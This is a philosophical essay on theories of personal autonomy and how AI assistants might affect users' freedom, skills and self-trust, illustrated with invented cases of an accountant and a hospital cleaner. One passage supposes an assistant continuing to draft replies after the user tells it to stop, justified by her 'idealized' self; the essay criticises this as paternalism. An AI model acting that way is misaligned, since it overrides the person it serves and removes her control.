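# Self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization in the use of AI assistants

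## What theories of personal autonomy try to explain

Personal autonomy is the condition of a person who runs her own life by reasons, values and motives that are her own. The word comes from the Greek for self-rule and also applies to provinces and peoples. Philosophers distinguish personal autonomy from moral autonomy, Immanuel Kant's name for the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. A person can show personal autonomy in choosing a career, a religion or a hobby, and even in doing something wrong. Philosophers also tend to distinguish personal autonomy from freedom. On the usual division, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. Some of the theorists below, however, count freedom as part of autonomy.

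A person can be autonomous in her life as a whole or in a particular part of it. An addicted smoker may direct her affairs well in general but have no control over her smoking. Theorists would say she has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy with respect to cigarettes.

Hardly anyone disputes that addiction and brainwashing are examples of lost autonomy, but there is disagreement about why. Every choice has causes outside the chooser, such as her upbringing, her friends' advice or the day's news. Most of these influences feed into her decision, but a few take the decision away from her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy has to distinguish these two kinds of influence, which is hard because a single mind contains no second party to point to. When an army dictates which laws a president signs, an observer can identify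 two decision-makers, whereas an observer of an addict driven by a craving sees only one person.

### Capacity and status

One intuition behind the concept is that autonomy is the ability to weigh reasons, keep to a decision, and act on values that one recognises as one's own. Theorists sort these requirements into competence and authenticity. Competence includes reasoning, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception, while authenticity means that the motive is in some sense the person's own.

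Another intuition, older and more political, is that autonomy is a standing among other people. When the inhabitants of a region declare a right to live autonomously, they are denying that outsiders have authority over them, not describing how well they can govern themselves. A woman who tells her family that her marriage is her own affair makes the same kind of claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes political autonomy as the property of having others respect and heed one's decisions.

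Most philosophers hold that people have the status because they have the capacity. *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates respect for persons with respect for their exercise of the capacity. This supports a general right to act on one's own judgement, which gives other people duties not to interfere. Adults may overrule young children for their own good because young children have too little of the capacity, but competent adults are protected from such paternalism.

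Because of this connection, if the capacity is defined so demandingly that few people have it, the rest could lose their protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy therefore separates basic autonomy, which most adults must have on any plausible account, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. For a similar reason, the philosopher Uma Narayan sets a low standard, counting a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion.

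Capacity and status can also exist separately. A woman with excellent judgement may live under a guardian who signs everything for her. A head of state may hold every formal power while his generals make the decisions. Similarly, a person may have the authority to determine what she does while her motives determine it instead. She cannot give that authority away, because even if she resolves to follow another person's advice in everything, she has to treat her own resolution as decisive.

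### The deferential wife

The case that divides theorists most sharply comes from the moral philosopher Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in 1973. A wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and makes love when he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and gives her own friendships little weight. He does not give way to her on other matters in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and she is proud to serve him.

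Hill wanted to explain what is wrong with servility, which seemed to him as much a defect as arrogance. But if the deferential wife sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems entitled to complain. Hill argued that she violates a duty to herself by failing to treat herself as a moral equal. Later writers used the case to ask whether she governs her own life.

To make that question precise, the philosopher Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, considers a case in which the husband makes no threats, divorce would not ruin the wife, and deference is not the best of a bad set of options. Garnett concedes that this is unrealistic, since many and probably most women who commit to unequal relationships do so because social norms have made the alternatives worse. But a woman who defers grudgingly to keep a roof over her head has an external problem, much like the victim of a mugger.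 The artificial case excludes such problems, so any obstacle the woman faces lies in her own values.

It is then hard to say what is missing. She has options and can reason. She may have thought carefully about the duties of a wife and concluded that she is right to defer. She may well count as autonomous on endorsement theories, which treat a motive as a person's own if the person approves of it on reflection.

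Garnett presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Suppose self-government means government by one's true self. Human psychology is so malleable that deference can be fundamental to a person's character, and the wife may have acquired hers through the same kind of upbringing that gives everyone their basic values. In that case, her deference expresses her true self. If a theorist instead drops the true self and says she fails to govern herself because her values are false, he must explain why being wrong about what matters is a failure of self-government. Tracking the truth about value is good, but it seems to be a different good from governing oneself.

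Some theorists accept that the wife can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman holds that a preference for subservience meets the threshold for autonomy if it reflects what the woman most deeply cares about, though she considers such a woman less autonomous than one who rejects the norms that devalue autonomy. Paul Benson holds that the wife lacks autonomy if she does not regard herself as worthy to be the author of her conduct, however well she reasons. Andrea Westlund thinks the wife is not answerable for her commitments, because she would probably fall back on her husband's reasons if challenged. Marina Oshana disagrees with all three and holds that the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

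Garnett's own answer is close to Oshana's, except that he finds the subjection in the wife's attitude and not in any power her husband holds. She treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason in itself, whatever he wants. A robber creates the same kind of reason with a threat. If he had demanded a ring instead of a wallet, his victim would have had just as much reason to hand over the ring. The wife gives her husband's will this weight without being threatened. Following a doctor is different because the patient relies on the doctor's judgement, not her will. If the patient discovered that she wished him harm and had prescribed accordingly, he would take the drug she really thought best for him. Garnett concludes that the wife's choice of a deferential life may be fully autonomous even though the life she chooses contains less autonomy.

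This explains why both camps feel that they are right, but it also implies that a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband's interests, and now and then defies his wishes for his own good, is autonomous. Readers who objected to the first marriage may object to this one too. Garnett accepts the implication, arguing that if she lacks autonomy, so does the devoted parent of a baby.

The two intuitions conflict here, because denying the wife's autonomy contradicts her assessment of her own life. That may seem to treat her much as her marriage does, as someone whose view does not settle the matter. Westlund raises this worry about religious women who accept a subordinate position. Natalie Stoljar and others reply that judging someone to lack autonomy does not by itself imply disrespect. This reply holds only if a shortfall in capacity does not always lower a person's status, so that one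 can think a woman's choice imperfectly self-governed and still have no right to overrule it.

### Three distinctions among theories

Philosophers in the debate over the wife distinguish procedural from substantive theories. Procedural theories look at how a person forms or examines her motives, without restricting what those motives are. On these theories, a nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience and stands by it is autonomous in keeping it. Substantive theories add a requirement that itself expresses a value. Strong versions rule out certain choices because of their content, so nobody can autonomously choose to be a slave. Weak versions allow any choice but require a certain attitude towards oneself, so a patient who thinks her own judgement worthless does not consent autonomously, however long she deliberates.

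Procedural theories are attractive in a society whose members disagree about how to live, because they distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself rightly and give no one a pretext for correcting other people's values in the name of autonomy. Benson's counterexample is an eighteen-year-old student, successful and well liked, who feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look and spends a great deal of time and money trying to acquire it. She has absorbed the norm that appearance measures worth so thoroughly that she would probably not object to it even if she saw how she came by it. She may reflect competently and still have no independent check on the norm.

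On internalist theories, autonomy depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together, so an addict with no objection to her addiction governs herself when she takes the drug. On externalist theories, it also depends on the history of those attitudes, their fit with the reasons there are, or the person's circumstances. In Joseph Raz's example, a wild animal hounds a woman alone on a desert island day after day, and she has too few options to be autonomous, whatever her state of mind. A theory can be procedural without being internalist. On John Christman's procedural theory, autonomy depends on the history of a desire as well as the person's present attitude to it. Oshana's theory is externalist, but it does not make autonomy depend on what a person wants. On her view, a competent prisoner becomes autonomous once he walks out into suitable conditions, even if he would rather go back to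 his cell.

The last distinction concerns the role of other people in autonomy. Feminist philosophers at first distrusted autonomy because they associated it with the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. Many later redefined it as relational autonomy, a family of views on which social relations help cause autonomy or are part of what it is. On a causal view, a girl whose parents never ask for her opinion may grow up less autonomous because her judgement develops poorly. On a constitutive view, the relation itself can make someone less autonomous, so a serf lacks autonomy however good his judgement is, because his lord controls his everyday life.

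The choice between these views determines what an investigator should look for. On a causal view, a bad relationship damages a person's autonomy only if it impairs her abilities, whereas on a constitutive view it can do all its damage before any ability changes. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett defends a constitutive view in which autonomy is resistance to subjection by other people's wills. On this view, an easily manipulable person whom nobody happens to manipulate is lucky rather than autonomous. Critical reflection and a sense of one's own worth still matter, because they make a person harder to subject to someone else's will.

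### AI assistants

AI assistants are usually built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. They answer questions, give advice, draft text, keep users company and act for them. Each of these activities affects something that some theorist considers central to autonomy. An assistant that explains a lease to a tenant adds to the options she knows she has. One that advises her to leave her job supplies reasons, which she may test or simply adopt. When it drafts her letter of resignation, it produces the words in which she answers for the decision, and when it picks and books her flights, it takes over part of the routine control that Oshana cares about. As a companion, it may affect whether she thinks her own view of her marriage is worth having. Garnett's contrast between judgement and will also applies, though awkwardly. A user who treats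 a recommendation as evidence of what is best for her resembles the patient with his doctor. One who follows it simply because the assistant made it looks more like the wife, except that it is unclear whether she is deferring to the developer's will, the assistant's or no one's.

Catriona Mackenzie (2021), in *Relational autonomy*, proposes that the rival theorists have been describing different dimensions of one concept. She calls these self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization, which are roughly a person's freedom and opportunities, her ability to live by her own values, and her sense of being entitled to direct her life. She holds that the three are distinct but causally affect one another. Her proposal raises the question of whether an assistant could strengthen one dimension while weakening another, for example by widening a person's opportunities while weakening her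 skills or her confidence in her own judgement. It also raises the question of whether the user's approval would reveal such a loss. Hill's deferential wife approves of her life, and if something is missing from it, her approval has not revealed it.

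## The view that autonomy is endorsing one's own motives

Endorsement theories have trouble with the deferential wife, but their proponents started from a different case, addiction, in which a person seems to lose control of his life to something in his own mind. They hold that a motive is a person's own when his attitudes towards that motive support it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its classic form in 1971. Gerald Dworkin based a theory of autonomy on a similar idea, and John Christman later revised it to take account of a person's past.

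### Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman

Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. Other animals have these too, but human beings also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack certain desires. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt is interested in second-order desires of a different kind, which he calls second-order volitions. To have one is to want a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves one to act.

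Frankfurt illustrates this view with three addicts who have the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in to the craving, he can truthfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which desire he should act on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own. All three men take the drug, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour alone whose motive is his own.

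An everyday case shows how the theories differ. Lena, an accountant, answers work messages every evening after dinner, though she also wants to leave her phone in a drawer. On Frankfurt's theory, the habit is her own if she wants to be moved by her desire to answer. She need not have thought hard about it, since Frankfurt allows that some people conform to their higher-order volitions without effort. If she wants to be moved by her desire to put the phone away but answers anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict.

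For Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of one's higher-order preferences and values. He treats it as a feature of a person's life more than of single acts, so one evening with the phone shows little about whether Lena is autonomous. She is autonomous if she can ask why she answers, perhaps from conscientiousness or from fear of looking lazy, and can act on her conclusion, whether she keeps the habit or drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dworkin for a further component of self-rule, that other people must not manipulate the person's deliberation. If Lena's employer had lied to her about how late her colleagues work, even careful reflection would not make the habit fully her own.

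Christman considers the mere capacity to reflect on one's motives too weak a condition for autonomy. A person might never use it and go on acting from traits that she would reject if she examined them. An unwilling addict might reflect clearly on how addiction is ruining him and still be unable to stop. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman instead proposes a hypothetical test, which he applies to people who are competent and have access to minimally accurate information.

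The test applies to one desire or trait at a time. A person is autonomous with respect to it if reflecting on it, in light of how she came to have it, would not leave her feeling deeply alienated from it. To be alienated from a trait is to dislike it, to feel constricted by it as though by an outside force, and to want to reject it and resist its effects. Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits she would reject in this way. He also excludes reflection under conditions that fix its result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, torture, intimidation, or an education that leaves little opportunity to raise questions.

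Christman chose non-alienation because the older term, "identification", is ambiguous. Identification can mean admitting that one has a trait, which is too weak a test because an addict can admit to his addiction. It can also mean approving of the trait, which is too strong because people have many faults that are authentically theirs and that they do not approve of. Non-alienation requires more than admission but less than approval, so someone who accepts her own short temper with a certain irony would meet this condition.

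On Christman's theory, a person judges a trait in light of its history, and can dislike the history but still accept the trait. His example is someone who thinks his upbringing was too restrictive but accepts how he turned out. Suppose Lena acquired her habit of replying promptly under a former manager who humiliated anyone who took more than an hour to reply. She has forgotten this and believes she is simply conscientious. On Frankfurt's theory, the habit is hers because she wants to be moved by it now. On Dworkin's, she is probably autonomous, since she can question the habit and change it. On Christman's, the answer depends on how she would react to the memory. If remembering the manager would make her want to be rid of the urge, she is not autonomous with respect to it, even if nobody ever reminds her. If she would think him a bully but still be glad that she replies promptly, she is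 autonomous with respect to it.

### Why the view attracts

These theories can explain what is wrong in addiction without objecting to drugs, because the unwilling addict's trouble is that he is at odds with his own motive. Frankfurt does not restrict the grounds on which a person forms a second-order volition. They need not be moral, and the person may even be capricious. Similarly, a theorist can discuss Lena's autonomy without deciding whether working in the evening is a good way to live.

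This neutrality matters a great deal in politics. In the liberal tradition Christman discusses, state power is legitimate only if citizens can freely support the principles behind it. If the conditions of autonomy favoured certain personalities or ways of life, everyone else's support would seem to count for less.

Endorsement theories also limit paternalism, because they treat the person's own values as the relevant evidence. Lena's sister may think that Lena's evenings are wretched, but her dislike of the habit is not enough to justify taking the phone away in the name of Lena's autonomy. She has to show that Lena rejects the habit, or would reject it if she knew where it came from.

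The argument does not require people to know themselves well. Christman grants that much of what moves a person, including habit and demeanour, lies outside conscious reflection, and that psychoanalysis, though controversial, gives one of the starkest accounts of how badly people can misunderstand themselves. He still thinks it important to treat citizens as the fundamental representatives of their own values and to ask them to give reasons for those values. This is a moral reason to defer to a person's judgement, and it holds even when her judgement is often mistaken.

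### The regress

A second-order volition is itself a desire. If Lena's desire to answer her messages needs the support of a desire to be moved by it, the supporting desire seems to need support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series without being arbitrary by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, because he then decides that no question about higher orders remains. A man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can dismiss the question of whether he wants to have that desire.

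Gary Watson, who defended a rival theory of free agency, objected that a person can be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his first-order desires wins, and that adding desires to a conflict only produces more competing desires. If decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires, then commitment makes a motive one's own, and the hierarchy becomes secondary. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson observed that someone deciding what to do usually asks which option is most worth pursuing, not which of her desires she would like to prevail.

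Watson replaced the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles he would say make up a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. He acts freely when those values determine what he does. On this theory, the questioning stops because a person can criticise some of his values only by relying on others, so he cannot step back from all of them at once.

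Watson's account answers the regress better than Frankfurt's does, but it leaves open where the values came from. Watson does separate values from attitudes that rest on upbringing alone, such as an aversion to divorce that a person still feels after she no longer sees any reason for it. But if her upbringing has also convinced her that divorce is wrong, the aversion agrees with her considered judgement and counts as one of her values.

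*Disputing Autonomy* sorts hierarchical theories by how they respond to the regress. Structural theorists, including Frankfurt, end it by appealing to some feature of the person's present will. Procedural theorists, including Dworkin and Christman, end it by setting conditions on how the person reflects, so that a judgement needs no higher endorsement if she reached it in the right way. Procedural theorists then have to specify what the right way is, and manipulation is the hardest test of their answer.

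### Manipulation of the endorser

A skilled manipulator can, as Killmister puts it in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, manipulate a person "all the way down", so that she approves of the desires he has given her. Frankfurt was prepared to accept much of this. He thought that if someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them might be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each fully responsible for turning it on. But a person could be responsible for acting on a desire without governing the part of her life that it controls.

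The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that challenges this view. Ann is a philosopher who happily gives nearly all her time to her work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more rounded life and limits her hours. The dean wants Beth to work more and secretly arranges a brain procedure that gives her the same values as Ann. Beth now works as long as Ann, with equal enthusiasm. If autonomy depends only on a person's present psychology, the two women must be equally autonomous, which few people would accept.

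Christman's historical test is a reply to cases of this kind. In his example, a woman remains devoted to revolutionary activity only because people kidnapped and tortured her long ago and she has suppressed the memory. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it, however strongly she endorses it today. The reply works here because the kidnappers left her with other values on which she could base an objection.

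Killmister discusses a harder case. Meredith, a young woman, has recently begun a relationship with a much older man, who says he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. She thinks it over and decides to have implants. If she learned that her desire came from patriarchal ideas of beauty, she might feel alienated from it. But if she has absorbed those ideas completely, she may approve of the upbringing that gave them to her. Christman's critics conclude that his test fails when manipulation has been most successful.

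Killmister thinks the critics are assuming that people have a true self untouched by society. If Meredith's upbringing shaped only some of her values, she can compare those with the rest, and if they still fit together, they have plausibly become hers. If it shaped all of them, she has no other values that a critic could appeal to on her behalf. Killmister accepts that even these values make up the person's self and are in principle compatible with autonomy.

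This defence is persuasive for upbringing, since everyone's basic values come from somewhere. It is less persuasive for Beth, because anyone who defends her earlier values is appealing to the woman she was before the procedure, who had a social history like anybody else's. If the altered Beth discovered what the dean did, she might be furious with him and still be glad that she no longer wastes time on her old hobbies. She would then view her devotion favourably, given its history, and so would pass the test.

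Christman could still exclude her by arguing that the procedure had distorted her reflection. But Killmister points out that Christman lists manipulation as one of the distorting factors without saying what counts as manipulation, so an investigator would not know which further facts about Meredith to look for. Mele tries to supply a definition. Roughly, he holds that a person is not autonomous with respect to an attitude if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for self-control and she cannot in practice shed it, unless she arranged this herself or has other attitudes, free of the same defect, that support it. This condition excludes Beth, but Killmister objects that it also excludes the respect for evidence that parents instil in small children before the children can evaluate it, without which nobody could reflect at all.

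Christman's reply therefore succeeds when enough of a person's other values have survived for her to object. When too few have survived, someone else has to judge that a condition has spoiled her reflection, and she may disagree. An endorsement theorist can insist that the judge is assessing only how she reflected, not what she concluded, but the verdict is still no longer wholly hers.

### Four endorsement tests for an assistant

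Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman assessed people's motives. An endorsement test for an AI assistant applies the same idea to what the assistant does. Under this test, an answer, a reminder or a booking respects the user's autonomy if she approves of it and of how it influences her. The theories leave open when she must approve and how much she must know. Suppose Lena now has an assistant that drafts replies to her work messages every evening and alerts her when they are ready.

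On the simplest version, only the person's present approval counts. The assistant can ask Lena whether she wants the drafts, and her answer settles the matter. It cannot rely on her sending them, because the log would look the same whether she sent them gladly or gave in to them. Her answer is not always reliable either. Watson noticed that some desires affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks their object worth pursuing only while she has the desire. If Lena says yes at ten at night, just after an angry message from a client, the assistant would need to know whether she would have said the same at breakfast.

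The test might instead require later approval, so that the drafts are acceptable if Lena is glad of them when she looks back. This removes the effect of a passing mood. But the assistant has to act before then, so it needs to forecast her attitude. It also needs a reason for choosing one date over another and for trusting Lena's later judgement over her present one. Later judgement is not always better, as Derek Parfit showed with the example of poets who become worse critics of their own work as they age. The forecast would also have to include the effects of the drafts, since a year of ready-made replies could change what Lena expects of an evening, and so her opinion of the drafts.

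A more demanding version, the closest of the four to Christman's test, requires approval after informed reflection. The drafts pass if Lena would not reject them knowing how the assistant works, how it has influenced her, and how she came to want its help. The assistant would need to know the history of her habit as well as that of its own prompts. It may have a complete log of the prompts, but it has no record of the manager she has forgotten. It would also have to know which conditions, such as exhaustion or fear of dismissal, would distort her thinking. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its assistant Claude to behave, describes acceptable forms of reliance as those "a person would endorse on reflection", as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

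An assistant could avoid some of the guesswork by giving Lena the facts and asking her to think about them. Christman describes two difficulties with this. One is that reflecting on something can disturb it. He imagines someone telling her longtime partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. A person who re-examines her own commitments can weaken them in the same way.

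Reflection can also mislead people about what they want. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue but still married to his estranged wife. When he reflects on his feelings, his sense of duty leads him to describe them as a friend's concern for a relative. His jealousy and his dread of losing Sue are better evidence of what he wants. If an assistant asked Jude for his considered view, his answer would be honest but mistaken.

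The last version requires approval by an idealized Lena who has all the relevant information, makes no errors in reasoning and never deceives herself. By definition, she cannot be ignorant or manipulated. Christman's test already idealizes somewhat, since it does not count reflection under distorting conditions. Full idealization would require far more of an assistant. It would have to know which values Lena would keep after all the corrections, and at what point the corrections would turn her into someone else.

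There may be no definite fact about what Lena's true self wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing debate over whether autonomy has to express a true self, and part of that debate is about whether true selves exist. Christman doubts that any single aspect of a person can be the true self, because different aspects matter in different settings. In a hospital, Lena's body may be what matters most about her, and elsewhere it may be her religion or ethnic group. Appealing to an idealized Lena is also dangerous in practice, because nobody can consult that Lena, and so the actual Lena has no way to show that the assistant has misjudged what her better self would want. If she told it to stop drafting replies, it could continue in the name of her autonomy, which is the kind of paternalism that endorsement theories were supposed to prevent.

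## Mackenzie's three dimensions and seven conditions

Catriona Mackenzie, an Australian philosopher, counts people's attitudes to their own motives as one of seven conditions of autonomy. She set out the list in "Three Dimensions of Autonomy", a chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), and developed it in further papers up to 2021. Most philosophers before her had treated autonomy as what she calls a unitary concept, one with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions, like "gold" or "elephant". They took self-governance to be its core and tested rival definitions on real and invented cases.

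No definition of autonomy won general agreement. Mackenzie thinks this is partly because people use the concept for different purposes in different settings. She also thinks that conditions about a person's identity and skills cannot cover all of these uses. For example, she sympathises with Marina Oshana's claim that nobody under another person's control is autonomous. But Oshana made freedom from such control necessary for self-governance, which implies that no prisoner governs himself. Some prisoners clearly do, since they make plans and keep their commitments under harsh conditions. John Christman avoided the problem by treating social conditions as requirements of justice, not of self-governance. Mackenzie keeps them within autonomy but puts them in a separate dimension, self-determination, so she can describe a prisoner as highly self-governing but barely self-determining.

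Mackenzie defines self-determination as having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life. Self-governance is having the skills to choose and act in line with one's practical identity. Practical identity, a term she takes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, covers the values, commitments and self-image that give a person reasons to act. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to direct one's life and to determine one's own reasons. Self-determination has two conditions, freedom and opportunity. Self-governance also has two, competence and authenticity, and self-authorization has three: accountability, self-evaluative attitudes and social recognition.

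An invented example can illustrate how an AI assistant might affect each condition, though it is not evidence of what usually happens. Denise, a hospital cleaner, is thinking of training as a nurse and talks the plan over with an assistant.

### Freedom and opportunity

Mackenzie's freedom condition covers political liberties, such as freedom of expression, association and religion, and personal ones, such as freedom of movement and freedom from coercion, manipulation, exploitation and violence. She expects wide agreement on the core of the list and disputes at its edges. Some bioethicists, for example, argue that a well-regulated market in eggs or body parts gives people more control over their lives. Mackenzie sides with critics who reply that it exploits people whose other choices are poor.

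In a later restatement, Mackenzie held that freedom from interference is not enough for self-determination. As the Polish philosopher Mateusz Penczek explains in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (2024), she also requires that nobody dominate the person. He describes self-determination as a social status more than an ability. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a study of technology that helps people in social life, similarly reports that comparable forms of help could feel empowering or oppressive, depending on whether users had real authority over the terms of that help.

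The freedom condition also lets Mackenzie say that the dean who secretly altered Beth's values violated her freedom, whatever Beth now thinks. Penczek defends Mackenzie's account in this way against manipulation cases generally. But the 2014 chapter lists manipulation without defining it, so Killmister's complaint against Christman applies to Mackenzie too.

Suppose Denise's contract forbids her to study while employed. Her assistant explains that the clause is probably unenforceable and helps her challenge it, and the hospital withdraws the clause. She is now freer. But if the hospital supplies the assistant and managers can read the conversations, she may stop asking it about pay or the union. Her employer has then gained power over what she dares to ask, even though nobody has forbidden the questions.

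For the opportunity condition, Mackenzie draws on Joseph Raz, whom Oshana follows on this point. Raz imagines a man alone in a pit who can eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. He has many choices, but none he could build a life from. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, uses the case to show that autonomy depends on the quality of the choices a person has. By options, Raz means activities such as pursuing a profession, raising children or belonging to a religious community. These depend on shared rules and skills that people learn by growing up in a culture, so one person cannot create them alone.

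Mackenzie prefers the vocabulary of the capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed. Its advocates ask what a person is actually able to do and be, taking into account whatever affects her ability to turn resources into a life she values. A training grant does little for Denise if every class clashes with her shifts. Ingrid Robeyns, who works in this tradition, lists fourteen capabilities, including mobility, paid and domestic work, and control over one's time. Mackenzie likes such lists but wants people to decide what belongs on them by deliberating in each context. Where freedom and opportunity conflict, as they do over the sale of body parts, she uses opportunity to decide which freedoms matter most.

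Denise's assistant may find a part-time course, a grant, and a shift pattern that fits both, which would turn a formal opportunity into one she can use. But it could also infer from her work history that she wants cleaning jobs and show her only supervisor posts, so that she gets as many suggestions as before but none for nursing.

Someone who has long had few options may also stop wanting what she cannot have, or never come to want it. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Mackenzie argues that the restriction then shapes a person's sense of who she is as well as what she can do. If Denise concludes that she is not the nursing type, a lack of opportunity has changed her practical identity.

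### Competence and authenticity

Competence is the set of skills a person needs to govern herself. Medical ethics sets a modest standard, requiring a patient to understand the relevant information, judge it in the light of her values and communicate a decision. Philosophers add critical reflection, self-control and decisiveness. Mackenzie thinks they have made the skills too intellectual. Drawing on Diana Meyers, who understands autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, she adds emotional, imaginative and social skills. A person needs to interpret her own feelings and those of others, to picture herself living differently, and to talk with other people, because she learns much of what she thinks in conversation. Hardy's Jude, who mistook his jealousy for a friend's concern, could reason well enough but on this view lacked an emotional skill.

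Since people acquire these skills from one another, Mackenzie rejects the idea that a person must be free of social influence to govern herself. Some relationships develop her skills and others stunt them, and the same could be true of conversations with an assistant. If Denise cannot imagine being a student at her age, an assistant might describe an ordinary week, including the early placements and the first death on the ward, so she can judge whether she wants that life. After a quarrel with her husband about the plan, she could paste in his messages and ask the assistant what he feels, what she feels and what to reply. But if she did this after every quarrel, she might get out of practice at doing the emotional work herself.

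There is some evidence that people use chatbots for reflection. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users turned to them to explore meaning and moral dilemmas, especially in moments of existential uncertainty. It concludes that this gives users a sense of exploring for themselves while constraining the conditions in which they do so. The study uses self-determination theory, a psychological theory of the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Although this theory shares some terms with Mackenzie's account, the study did not measure Mackenzie's conditions.

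The authenticity condition concerns whether a person's values, commitments and reasons are her own. Mackenzie agrees with Christman that Frankfurt, Dworkin and Watson neglect the history of a person's motives, including the effects of an oppressive upbringing. She also objects that if autonomy requires wholehearted identification with one's motives, ambivalent people cannot be autonomous, although some inner conflict is part of having an identity. Other relational theorists drop authenticity for similar reasons, but Mackenzie keeps it because she does not see how to discuss self-governance without some account of the self that governs. She adopts Christman's non-alienation standard, which requires less than approval of one's motives. She also draws on Marilyn Friedman's theory that people act autonomously when they act on desires they have examined and approved as fitting their identity.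 Penczek thinks that any such condition faces the same regress problem as Frankfurt's theory.

Denise might tell her assistant that she is "not academic". If it asks when she first thought so, she may remember a teacher who said it about every girl from her estate, and decide that she does not accept the description. The same assistant could lower her authenticity by writing her application around an invented childhood dream of caring for others, which she rehearses for the interview and later tells as the truth. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, reports a related concern that AI involvement in identity-defining tasks may bypass self-exploration and embed generic narratives. Researchers have raised this concern about critical periods of development, and Denise's identity may be harder to alter than a teenager's.

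### Accountability and self-regard

In a 2008 article, translated as *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (2019), Mackenzie treated self-authorization as part of self-governance. She argued that for a person to have authority over her decisions, her reasons must express her practical identity, and she must also regard herself as a legitimate source of that authority, able and entitled to speak for herself. In 2014 Mackenzie called it a mistake to treat this second condition as necessary for self-governance and made self-authorization a separate dimension.

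The change affects what an investigator would look for. Formosa counts self-respect, self-trust and similar attitudes as competencies, so for him a woman who no longer trusts herself has lost an ability. On Mackenzie's later view, her abilities may be intact. She may fully understand her lease, and do well on a test of reading and reasoning, but still let her brother decide whether she signs it because she does not think the decision is hers to make.

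The accountability condition comes from Andrea Westlund and Paul Benson. A person meets it if she sees herself as someone who can answer for her values and decisions. She is prepared to explain them, to defend or revise them under questioning, and to expect the same of others. She need not answer to anyone in particular, win agreement, or face questions about everything she believes.

Nussbaum sees autonomy as more solitary. In her view, an autonomous person gives herself her own moral laws and denies that God is needed to justify them, which would make autonomy incompatible with much religious belief. Mackenzie rejects this interpretation. A believer who can discuss her faith and respond to criticism of it meets the accountability condition, while a dogmatist of any kind, who appeals to an authority to avoid thinking, does not. The same distinction applies to people who rely on assistants.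 Denise can accept an assistant's advice and remain accountable if she can say why it seemed good to her, but not if she can only say that the assistant recommended it.

An assistant can help with this by listing the questions her husband is likely to ask about money and childcare, and leaving the answers to her. If it writes the whole case instead, she may persuade him more easily. But if he asks a question the text does not cover, she may have to ask the assistant what her reasons are.

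Mackenzie's account of the self-evaluative attitudes relies on Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, who distinguish self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. Self-respect is regarding oneself as the moral equal of others and one's own views and claims as deserving a hearing. Self-trust is confidence in one's own convictions, feelings and judgements. Self-esteem is regarding one's life and commitments as worthwhile.

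A person can have one of these attitudes and lack another. Thomas Hill's deferential wife is proud of serving her husband, so she has self-esteem. She may also trust her own judgement about clothes, guests and the duties of a wife. But she lacks self-respect, because she gives her own claims less weight than his. A junior doctor may know that she has as much right to speak as her colleagues and believe that her work matters, yet lack self-trust because she doubts every diagnosis she makes. Benson's student, who thinks less of herself because she lacks the right look, seems to have low self-esteem.

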